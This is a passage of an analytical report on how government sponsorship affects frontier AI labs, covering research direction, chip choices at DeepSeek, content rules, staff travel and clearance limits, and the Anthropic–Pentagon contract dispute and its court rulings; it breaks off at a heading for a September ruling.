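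The cost of switching can also keep a government dependent on its champion. Suppose a ministry pays its champion £500 million a year for a service that a rival offers for £400 million. If the ministry had to spend £300 million on new software and training to switch, it would need three years to recover the money, and a minister who faces an election in two may decide to stay with the champion.

A 1979 study of Mexico's car industry by Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe, which Eden and colleagues cite, found that the government's bargaining power was greatest when foreign carmakers wanted to enter the market. The carmakers became more powerful once they had strong ties to local suppliers and dealers. A lab could gain power in the same way if its models run hospitals, tax offices and military systems.

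A company can also deliberately cultivate its sponsor. According to Davis and Cobb, a large property company based in Michigan persuaded the state legislature to pass a law that blocked an unwanted takeover, supposedly to save local jobs. They also note that companies that rely on government contracts may invite former senators and cabinet members onto their boards. They call giving a board seat to a representative of a powerful outside body "trading sovereignty for support". OpenAI has appointed a former director of the National Security Agency to its board. Such a director may help the company influence the government, but may also bring the government's priorities into the company.

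Capture and control can therefore exist at the same time. A ministry might dictate which foreign customers its champion can serve while the champion overcharges the ministry and helps write its safety rules. In Emerson's terms, each has a lot of power over the other, but neither has much of a power advantage.

The risk of capture is greatest if the sponsor drives the champion's rivals out of business. jhallard suggests that a government might choose a cooperative lab that is behind the leaders and give it so many resources that competitors leave the market. The champion would then have less reason to improve, and the government would have no other lab to turn to. A state can reduce this risk by keeping several labs in business, but that also makes its threats against any one of them more credible.

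## Effects on the direction of research

A government that pays for research expects some say in it, so it can influence what a lab works on without threats. It can specify the work, favour certain chips, limit what the lab publishes, or set rules for what the lab's models may output.

### Specifying the work

The Air Force study provides the best evidence on what happens when a sponsor chooses the topic. It compared conventional awards for a specified technology, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft, with open awards for ideas that companies proposed themselves.

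In the 2024 version of the paper, Howell, Rathje and colleagues analysed 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Several officials scored each application independently, and the available budget determined the cutoff, so no official could easily push a favoured company from just below it to just above. In simplified form, the economists estimated:

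Y = α + β₁·Award + β₂·(Award × Open) + controls

Y is 1 if the company later achieved a given outcome, such as a military contract outside the programme, and 0 otherwise. Award is 1 for winners, and Open is 1 for open competitions. The controls include the company's rank and the competition it entered. β₁ is the effect of winning a conventional award, and β₁ + β₂ is the effect of winning an open one. For military contracts, β₁ was −8.6 percentage points (statistically indistinguishable from zero) and β₂ was 20.0, so an open award raised a company's chance of a later contract by 11.4 points.

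| Later outcome | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military contract outside the programme | +11.4 points | No clear effect |
| Venture capital | +12 points | No effect |
| Any patent | +8.9 points | No gain, possibly a fall |
| Patent of above-median originality | +7 points | No effect |
| Further awards from the programme | No effect | Probably more likely |

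The size of the awards can't explain the difference, because a first open award was smaller, at about $50,000 compared with about $150,000 for a conventional one. The open competitions attracted somewhat different companies, which were more likely to have raised venture capital already. But among 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before they tried an open one, an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the conventional programme, broader topics led to more patents than narrow ones.

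Howell and colleagues suggest that open competitions work because companies can offer technologies that officials didn't know about. Conventional awards, which cover narrow topics, didn't make winners more likely to get patents, venture capital or the later contract they need before the military can use their technology. Later contracts are arguably a fairer test of these awards than patents or venture capital, because the Air Force uses narrow topics to request specific products, such as paint.

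For frontier developers, the results are more useful for deciding how a sponsor should word a request than for predicting how far it could redirect a large lab. India asked Sarvam AI for an Indian language model but left the company to work out how to build it. That is probably less risky than specifying the method, which the lab understands better than officials do.

Labs also influence what sponsors ask for. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), which examines the Pentagon's calls for academic AI research, argues that the military and researchers recruit each other. The calls direct researchers towards military problems, and the military chooses those problems partly based on what labs promise to deliver.

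Defence money doesn't necessarily displace private research. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used changes in defence spending to estimate that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research in an industry led companies to increase their privately funded research by 5 to 6 per cent. One explanation, which Howell and colleagues take from earlier work, is that a company invests its own money after winning a research contract because it hopes to receive later orders without competing for them.

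Funding that increases total research can still reduce research on some subjects. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) found signs that higher military spending increases innovation overall but crowds out patents on climate technology, though the estimates are very uncertain. If the pattern holds for AI, a defence sponsor might enlarge a lab's research budget while moving its best people away from fields such as medicine.

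### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

A sponsor that also wants a domestic chip industry has a reason to influence which chips its labs use. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, and a lab has to rewrite much of it before a model will run well on Huawei's Ascend chips. Training a model on Ascend chips is harder than running a finished one.

The claim that Chinese officials pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei comes mainly from a Financial Times report of August 2025, summarised in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). According to three unnamed sources, officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after it released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek then tried to train R1's successor, R2, on them but kept running into technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team never completed a successful training run, according to The Decoder's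 *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

The evidence is firmer for V4, which DeepSeek released in preview in April 2026. The company confirms in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that it tested a method for speeding up the model on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The method made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. At the time, DeepSeek published code for the method only for Nvidia's chips.

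It is less clear which chips were used to train V4. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, but that DeepSeek did not say which chips it had used. In February, a senior American official had said that DeepSeek trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. The United States bans the sale of those chips to China.

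In June a team that included Huawei said it had used at least 1,000 Ascend chips to post-train the larger V4-Pro. Post-training is the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) does not list DeepSeek among the participants. The result shows that Ascend chips can handle some training of a very large model, but not that DeepSeek trains its own models on them.

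DeepSeek has since put a lot of public engineering work into Huawei's Ascend chips. At the end of September it released versions of several of its software tools for them, according to Shan and Patel's *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026). On 1 December it published the software it uses to run its models on the chips, according to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026), an article in a state-run newspaper. It reportedly plans to train its V5 model on Ascend chips next, according to unnamed industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

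Official pressure is only one possible reason for this work. Liu (2026), in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*, cites market sources who say that Beijing is directly pressing AI companies to buy local chips, but American export controls also push companies towards them. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, reports that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers after Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Shan and Patel think that DeepSeek needs Huawei because it can't buy enough computing power elsewhere, and that Huawei needs a leading lab to demonstrate its chips.

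The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (2026) that the national AI fund invested in DeepSeek to align the lab's products with China's chip industry. That may be the fund's aim, but the investment can't have caused the work on V4, because DeepSeek released the model about two months before the fund bought its shares.

A lab and its sponsor can have different interests even if both want domestic chips to succeed. Suppose that adapting a lab's software to these chips would occupy a fifth of its research staff for a year, and that losing access to Nvidia chips before adapting would set its research back by half a year. The work is worthwhile for the lab only if the chance of losing access is above 0.2 / 0.5 = 40 per cent. A lab that puts the chance at 25 per cent would rather wait. Its sponsor might still want the work done now,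 because better software would help every other company that uses the domestic chips.

### Publication and open weights

A sponsor may want research kept secret so that rivals can't use it, and this secrecy can slow a whole field. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a method of encryption that GCHQ did not reveal until 1997. Academics at MIT invented the same method independently and published it in 1977, and it became the basis for much of the internet's security.

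A private lab with a government contract usually keeps more freedom than a government agency such as GCHQ. The Air Force programme, for example, funds no classified projects and publishes summaries of the winning proposals. Under a 1985 American directive, the government should leave the results of basic research unrestricted where possible, but classify work if national security requires secrecy. Labs are more likely to face limits on sharing what they learn from secret tests or from adapting a model for a classified network. They may also withhold other work that they can't easily separate from the secret work.

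Whether to allow open weights is a difficult choice for a sponsor. A lab that publishes a model's trained parameters lets anyone, including foreign armies, run and modify the model, and can't take it back. But publication can spread a country's technology. Zhang points out that DeepSeek's open models are used around the world, so adapting them to Chinese chips could increase demand for the chips. China's government therefore has a commercial reason to let DeepSeek keep publishing its models, as it did before it took state money.

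*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) gives preliminary evidence that open models could also help the Pentagon choose from more suppliers, maintain its systems and improve its cybersecurity. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models. But a government can change its mind as models become more dangerous, and a lab that depends on it would then find it harder to publish against its wishes.

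### What models may say

China and the United States both have rules about the political content of AI models, but the rules apply to different products. China's rules of August 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid, among other things, content that encourages people to overthrow the state. The US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers language models that federal agencies buy.

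| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Providers of public services in mainland China | Suppliers of language models to federal agencies |
| Main requirement | No content that threatens the political system or national unity | Factual accuracy and no deliberate ideological slant |
| How officials check | Security assessment and registration of services that could influence public opinion | Contract terms and documents from the supplier |
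| Possible penalty | Suspension of the service | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |
| Outside the rules | Research and products not offered to the public | Sales to private customers |

The Chinese requirements reach further into research. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies should prepare at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of the acceptable ones. Companies should also not train a model on a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful. A lab has to do this work before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

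An American lab can meet the order's requirements with much less work. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 relied heavily on documents that explain how a model works and how people should use it. A lab could also sell the government a separate version. But the order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so the current administration partly decides what counts as neutral. A lab that wants to avoid disputes and the cost of a second version may change the model that everyone uses.

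China's rules apply to every lab that offers a service to the public, and the American rules are conditions set by a buyer, so neither are interference in the strict sense. They still matter more to a sponsored lab, which has other support to lose if officials dislike its model's answers. China also uses rewards. Cheng and Lim argue that local governments rely mostly on subsidies, tax breaks and grants to align AI companies with national goals, and that the companies help shape the rules.

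Content rules could affect a model's work on unrelated tasks. Researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19 per cent of ordinary tests. The rate rose to 27 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. The researchers suspected that this was a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, but they could not establish the cause. Foreign users can partly work around such problems when a model's weights are open. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 in early 2025 to answer questions that the original avoided.

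### Safety research

A government can support safety research that a lab would struggle to do alone. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic on a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency could contribute classified knowledge that no lab could lawfully gather for itself. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter was 96 per cent accurate in early tests.

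Governments also pay for model evaluation and more general research. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund, backed by several partners, for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. A national champion benefits from such research even if others do it.

There is also evidence of government pressure to give safety less priority. In March 2025 WIRED reported that the US standards agency had told scientists working with its AI Safety Institute to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" and had dropped AI safety from the skills it wanted from them. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. It also called for contracts that allow any lawful use of a model, which would prevent a lab from imposing stricter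 limits.

Sponsors probably favour safety work that protects the state, such as securing models against theft or stopping them from helping terrorists. They have less reason to pay for research that would restrict their own use of a model. Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That decision concerned a public institute, so it does not show how much safety research a sponsored lab does compared with a similar lab without a sponsor.

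A government that owns shares in a lab may also hesitate to intervene on safety or content, as Zhang warns. The lab might then face fewer restrictions and have less reason to work on meeting them.

### Investors and customers steer research too

A lab without a government sponsor still has to satisfy its investors. Alibaba, for example, has reportedly made some of its investments in Chinese AI labs partly in credits for its own cloud service, an approach Zhang compares with the national AI fund's strategy. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to make Amazon its main training partner and to help develop the software for Amazon's Trainium chips. This arrangement is quite similar to DeepSeek's work with Huawei.

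Competition can also make a lab secretive without any pressure from the state. When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training methods, and gave competition as one of its reasons. Commercial customers also influence what a lab researches. For example, a lab has more reason to improve a model's ability to write code if companies will pay for it.

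A private investor usually has less power than a government to stop a lab from turning to other companies. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, for example, but Anthropic also trains its models on chips from Google and Nvidia. A customer that dislikes a model's political answers can buy a different model, while the Chinese government requires any lab that offers a public chatbot in China to follow its rules on content.

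## Effects on hiring and the movement of staff

A government can also influence a lab's research by restricting its staff. Security clearances and citizenship rules limit who can do certain jobs, export controls limit which colleagues can share technology with each other, and travel approval limits where staff can go. Clearances and citizenship rules usually come with government contracts, but export controls and travel approval can also affect a lab that has never taken state support.

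### Travel controls on Chinese AI staff

In March 2025, weeks after the R1 model made DeepSeek famous, The Information reported that the company's executives had stopped some model developers from travelling abroad freely. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* says that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, was holding the passports of key staff. The employer therefore enforced the rule, but The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that it was unclear whether officials had asked for it.

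Chinese authorities warned leading AI founders and researchers against visiting the United States but did not ban such trips. They reportedly feared that travellers would leak information or that the US government would detain executives as bargaining chips. The government of Zhejiang, the province where High-Flyer has its headquarters, began screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders.

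Weaker evidence, from Noqta's *China Limits Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at DeepSeek, Alibaba* (2026), suggests that Zhejiang officials also told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek. If they did, the instruction did not stop ByteDance from hiring the DeepSeek researcher Guo Daya in 2026, for pay that could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, according to Wang's *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (2026).

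A Bloomberg report, republished as ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), said that by May 2026 Chinese government agencies required some leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to report their trips. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. Staff often hand their passports to their employer, and The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says that company policy is hard to distinguish from government guidance.

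Beijing then added written rules. Since 1 July, investment regulations have restricted companies from sending technical staff abroad, or arranging training there, in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Rules that took effect on 15 September let officials stop citizens who have broken export or technology-transfer rules from leaving the country if the breach may endanger its industrial or technological security, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, said in its summary of the report that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear how many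 families it covered.

DeepSeek collected passports more than a year before the national AI fund bought shares, so state investment did not cause the first restrictions there. Officials seem to have cared more about how important a person's work was than about who owned the company. The approval list still counts as interference, because officials apply it to selected people and not to everyone under a general rule. Staff at a sponsored lab are probably more likely to be on such a list, because sponsorship shows that the government considers the lab important.

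### American clearances and citizenship rules

A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information. In the United States, normally only citizens qualify, although the government occasionally gives limited access to a foreigner with rare skills. An employer has to sponsor each application, and the employer needs its own approval, which requires a government agency or an already cleared contractor to vouch for it. A lab without classified work therefore can't get staff cleared in advance, and the checks can take many months.

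Some contracts for unclassified government work also have citizenship rules. The table shows how the rules might affect a hypothetical American lab with 1,000 staff.

| Work | Staff | Who can usually do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the general model | 300 | Anyone with a right to work, unless export controls cover the technology |
| Building and selling commercial products | 620 | The same |
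| Running the model on a government cloud for sensitive unclassified data | 40 | Often only citizens, sometimes permanent residents too |
| Installing and repairing the model on a secret military network | 30 | Citizens with a secret clearance |
| Testing the model with classified nuclear information | 10 | Citizens with a clearance from the Department of Energy |

Only 4 per cent of the staff need a clearance, and another 4 per cent have jobs with a citizenship rule, but these requirements can have a larger effect on the rest of the lab. If the model starts giving wrong answers on the secret network, the person who best understands the problem may be a Canadian researcher on the training team. The cleared engineer can't show the researcher the answers, so someone first has to reproduce the fault with unclassified data. After a few such cases, managers may prefer to hire citizens even for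 research jobs that don't legally require them.

American law limits how far a sponsored lab can favor citizens in hiring. An employer generally can't reject citizens, refugees or most permanent residents because of their citizenship status unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. This protection doesn't cover people on temporary work visas, who include many AI researchers. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX had said that export law required it to do so, which the department disputed. The government dropped the case in 2025.

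The government can also withdraw clearances to put pressure on a company. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Krebs resigned a week later. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances, so even a company with little classified work can face this pressure.

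### Export controls within a lab

Under American export law, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States may need the same licence it would need to send the technology to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt, but people on work visas are not. Upadhyay (2026), in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, warns that companies often overlook this risk because nothing physically leaves the country. Whether a lab needs a licence depends on the technology and the colleague's nationality, so it might need one to share a chip design with a Chinese engineer but not with a French one.

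The June 2026 order against Anthropic went much further, because it covered every foreign person, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated the model as controlled technology and its remote use as an export. Three earlier Commerce Department opinions had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Under the new interpretation, a foreign researcher could need a licence to query a model they had helped to train.

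Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the order applied equally to Anthropic's British and Chinese employees.

The letter that later exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos also recorded that the company had "committed to work with the U.S. government" on standards and releases for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter shows that the staff's access to their own company's model was at stake in the talks, but it does not establish that Anthropic made this commitment in exchange for the exemption.

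### Why nationality limits are costly

Studies of AI researchers usually treat the country of a person's first degree as a rough proxy for country of origin. By this measure, 42 per cent of top-tier researchers worked abroad in 2022, down from 55 per cent in 2019, according to the EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*.

More recent figures show how much the United States relies on researchers from abroad. The Economist traced the education of almost 4,000 researchers who wrote papers for NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, in December 2025. Of those at American institutions, about 35 per cent had a first degree from China and about as many had one from the United States. The remaining 30 per cent or so had mostly studied in other countries. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the 2019 shares as 27 per cent from China and 31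 per cent from the United States.

These figures probably overstate how many people a citizenship rule would exclude from a frontier lab. Many researchers who studied abroad have since become American citizens or permanent residents, and leading labs publish only part of their work. The Economist found that 15 per cent of 483 people who contributed to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, though the group included marketing and design staff.

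If a lab may hire only citizens, it has to go further down its ranked list of applicants to fill its posts. When a share p of applicants is eligible, and they are spread evenly through the list, a lab that wants to hire n people has to go down to about position n/p. To hire 20 people when 40 per cent are eligible, it has to go down to position 20 / 0.4 = 50, turning away 30 applicants whom it ranked above the last person it hired. The same rule would probably harm hiring more at a champion in a smaller country, which has fewer citizens to choose from.

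A rejected researcher may also go to a rival. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. Even a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

The Economist found that 68 per cent of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China had stayed there in 2025, up from about a third in 2019. Among those who had earned a graduate degree abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12 to 28 per cent. These figures predate the travel approval rules reported in May 2026, so they can't show whether such rules help keep people in the country or discourage others from returning. Bloomberg warned that engineers with global ambitions might leave earlier in their careers, before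 officials consider them important enough to restrict.

DeepSeek may be less exposed to this problem than other Chinese labs, because none of the core contributors to R1 had a foreign degree.

### Employee protests over military work

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would let the contract expire the following year. It also published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

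The protest changed Google's policy for several years but did not stop the programme, which Palantir and other contractors took over. Google's staff lost influence over time. The company fired about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025. Its agreement with the Pentagon followed in July.

Employees tried again in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to accept broader military uses of Claude. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies not to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. OpenAI signed its classified-network agreement anyway. A few days later, after criticism from staff and the public, it added wording on domestic surveillance.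 A senior hardware executive at OpenAI resigned over the deal.

In April hundreds of Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified military work. The letter had no visible effect, since Google was one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's announcement of 1 May.

The 2018 protesters may have had more success partly because they asked Google to give up a small contract. By 2026 the Pentagon had several suppliers, and a lab that refused could see what was happening to Anthropic. Researchers can still threaten to resign, but that threat is weaker in China, where a researcher who can't travel can move to ByteDance but not to a lab in California.

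### The sponsor's case

Governments have good reason to worry about espionage. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. A lab can't easily protect its work from a determined intelligence service by itself, because it can't see secret warnings about job applicants. A government can share such warnings with a lab it trusts, so closer ties are valuable even to a lab that doesn't need money.

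Some American politicians want broader limits. Han reports in *US should consider barring Chinese citizens from its national labs, Senate hears* that a Senate hearing discussed barring Chinese citizens from the US national laboratories. A private lab that works with those laboratories might then have to keep its Chinese staff off joint projects. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue instead for vetting people by the risk they pose, so that American labs can keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad. That seems the better approach, because nationality is a poor guide to whether someone will steal secrets, and a ban on one nationality does nothing about spies of another. Broad suspicion also does harm. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled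 them.

Chinese officials can also argue that travel controls keep scarce skills in the country. Their fears of losing skilled staff grew after Meta bought Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing later ordered the companies to undo the deal. The controls may reduce losses of talent in the short run, but they do not make a lab more attractive to potential recruits.

Pay and visas can make a lab more attractive. The Economist reports that China's Qiming Plan offers returning researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000), generous grants and help with housing. This package may persuade a young professor to come home, but Guo's reported pay at ByteDance was about 140 times the Qiming salary. State salaries are unlikely to determine where the best-known researchers at frontier labs work.

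Labs depend on the government for visas to hire foreign researchers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. A lab that paid the fee for 50 researchers would spend $5 million. His proclamation let the homeland security secretary exempt a whole company if its hiring was in the national interest. Exempting one lab but not its rivals would be a form of sponsorship.

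## Government interference and its legal limits

A visa fee that every employer has to pay is general regulation, and an army that switches to a model with looser terms is making an ordinary buyer's choice. Neither is interference, but the difference can be hard to tell. A government both buys from suppliers and makes the rules, so an official who is angry with a supplier can often find a rule to use against it.

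### A test for interference

The commentary site Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, argues that the trouble starts when a government punishes a company with powers outside the transaction they disagree about. That idea gives a workable test:

A state interferes with a lab if it uses powers outside the disputed transaction to change a decision that belongs to the lab.

Government interference can affect any of the four kinds of decision that make up a lab's autonomy: those about its research, its staff, its customers and their permitted uses, and its ownership. Suppose a health ministry pays a lab £10 million a year for a chatbot and wants to use it to screen benefit claims, which the lab forbids. The ministry can offer £15 million or buy from someone else, as any customer could. It is interfering if it gets the planning minister to delay the lab's new data centre,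 or if it persuades the tax office, which is happy with the chatbot, to cancel a separate contract. Ministers might dispute the second example by replying that the government is a single customer.

General rules also come from outside the transaction, so they need an exception. The exception should cover only rules that apply to every company in the same position and whose criteria officials publish in advance. The licence requirement that the US government placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026 met neither condition.

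The test doesn't settle whether interference is illegal or wrong. A government may have a good reason, for example, to stop a hostile state from buying a lab. The test also misses pressure within a transaction. A ministry that provides half of a lab's revenue can change the lab's policy just by threatening to stop buying, which would count as a buyer's choice under the test. This gap matters most for a national champion with few other customers.

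### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes lethal autonomous warfare as a model identifying a target, determining that the conditions for an attack are met and launching the strike on its own.

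Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the main dates from the opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the wording.

According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to force the company to drop its limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. He said the Pentagon was entitled to choose its contractors, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

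The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it. In early March he formally designated Anthropic under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

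The talks had not quite ended when Hegseth made his formal decision on 3 March. The next day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". On 6 March he said publicly that there were no negotiations, according to *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### What an "any lawful use" clause changes

An "any lawful use" clause lets the customer use the model for anything the law permits, including uses the lab would forbid. American agencies can legally buy some records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argued in February that a powerful model could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite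 the policy.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Accepting Anthropic's limits could still have caused difficulty, because someone would have had to decide whether a particular operation crossed them, possibly in the middle of a war.

OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" wording in its agreement. Days later, the two sides added a ban on deliberately surveilling Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon was evidently willing to accept some written limits, though the full contracts are not public and the wording may leave the Pentagon more room than Anthropic's did.

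Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model without government approval if soldiers depend on it. The rule is an ordinary condition of purchase if it covers only the versions the military uses, but it would be closer to interference if it stopped a lab from changing the model it sells to everyone else.

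A European lab would have to rely on its contract in a similar dispute. As Constantin points out, the EU's AI Act exempts AI used only for defence or national security.

### The argument for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how a country fights. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and missile manufacturers do not approve targets. Congress and the courts can restrict military surveillance if existing law is too weak.

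AI also creates a practical problem because the supplier shapes how a model behaves and can change that behavior in the next version. In a memo that Hegseth relied on, Michael pointed to Anthropic's power to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

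Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It had stated its limits openly and did not claim a right to the Pentagon's business, and the Pentagon could buy another model. If a government can damage a supplier's other business whenever the supplier refuses a term, the supplier has little freedom to refuse, and its competitors will see that they face the same risk.

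The government's own conduct weakened its claim that Claude was dangerous. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it, according to a summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* by Clearinghouse, a litigation database. By threatening to use the Defense Production Act, the government also treated Claude as essential to national defence.

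Both arguments can be right. The Pentagon had a good reason to stop relying on a model whose limits it could not accept, but that reason did not justify stopping a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounting.

### The August ruling in California

Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under the older of the two laws go to an ordinary federal court, while those under the newer one go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Neither case was an appeal of the other.

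Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked several of the government's measures in March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. She also found that it had violated the Fifth Amendment by acting without giving Anthropic enough notice or a chance to respond.

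Lin threw out the designation under the older law, which covers sabotage and similar attacks on military systems. Anthropic's limits were contract terms that the company could not enforce technically once the Pentagon had installed Claude, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon was using the model. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which she called a "secondary boycott".

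The Pentagon also continued to pursue work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin considered inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026). Lin wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

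### The September ruling in Washington

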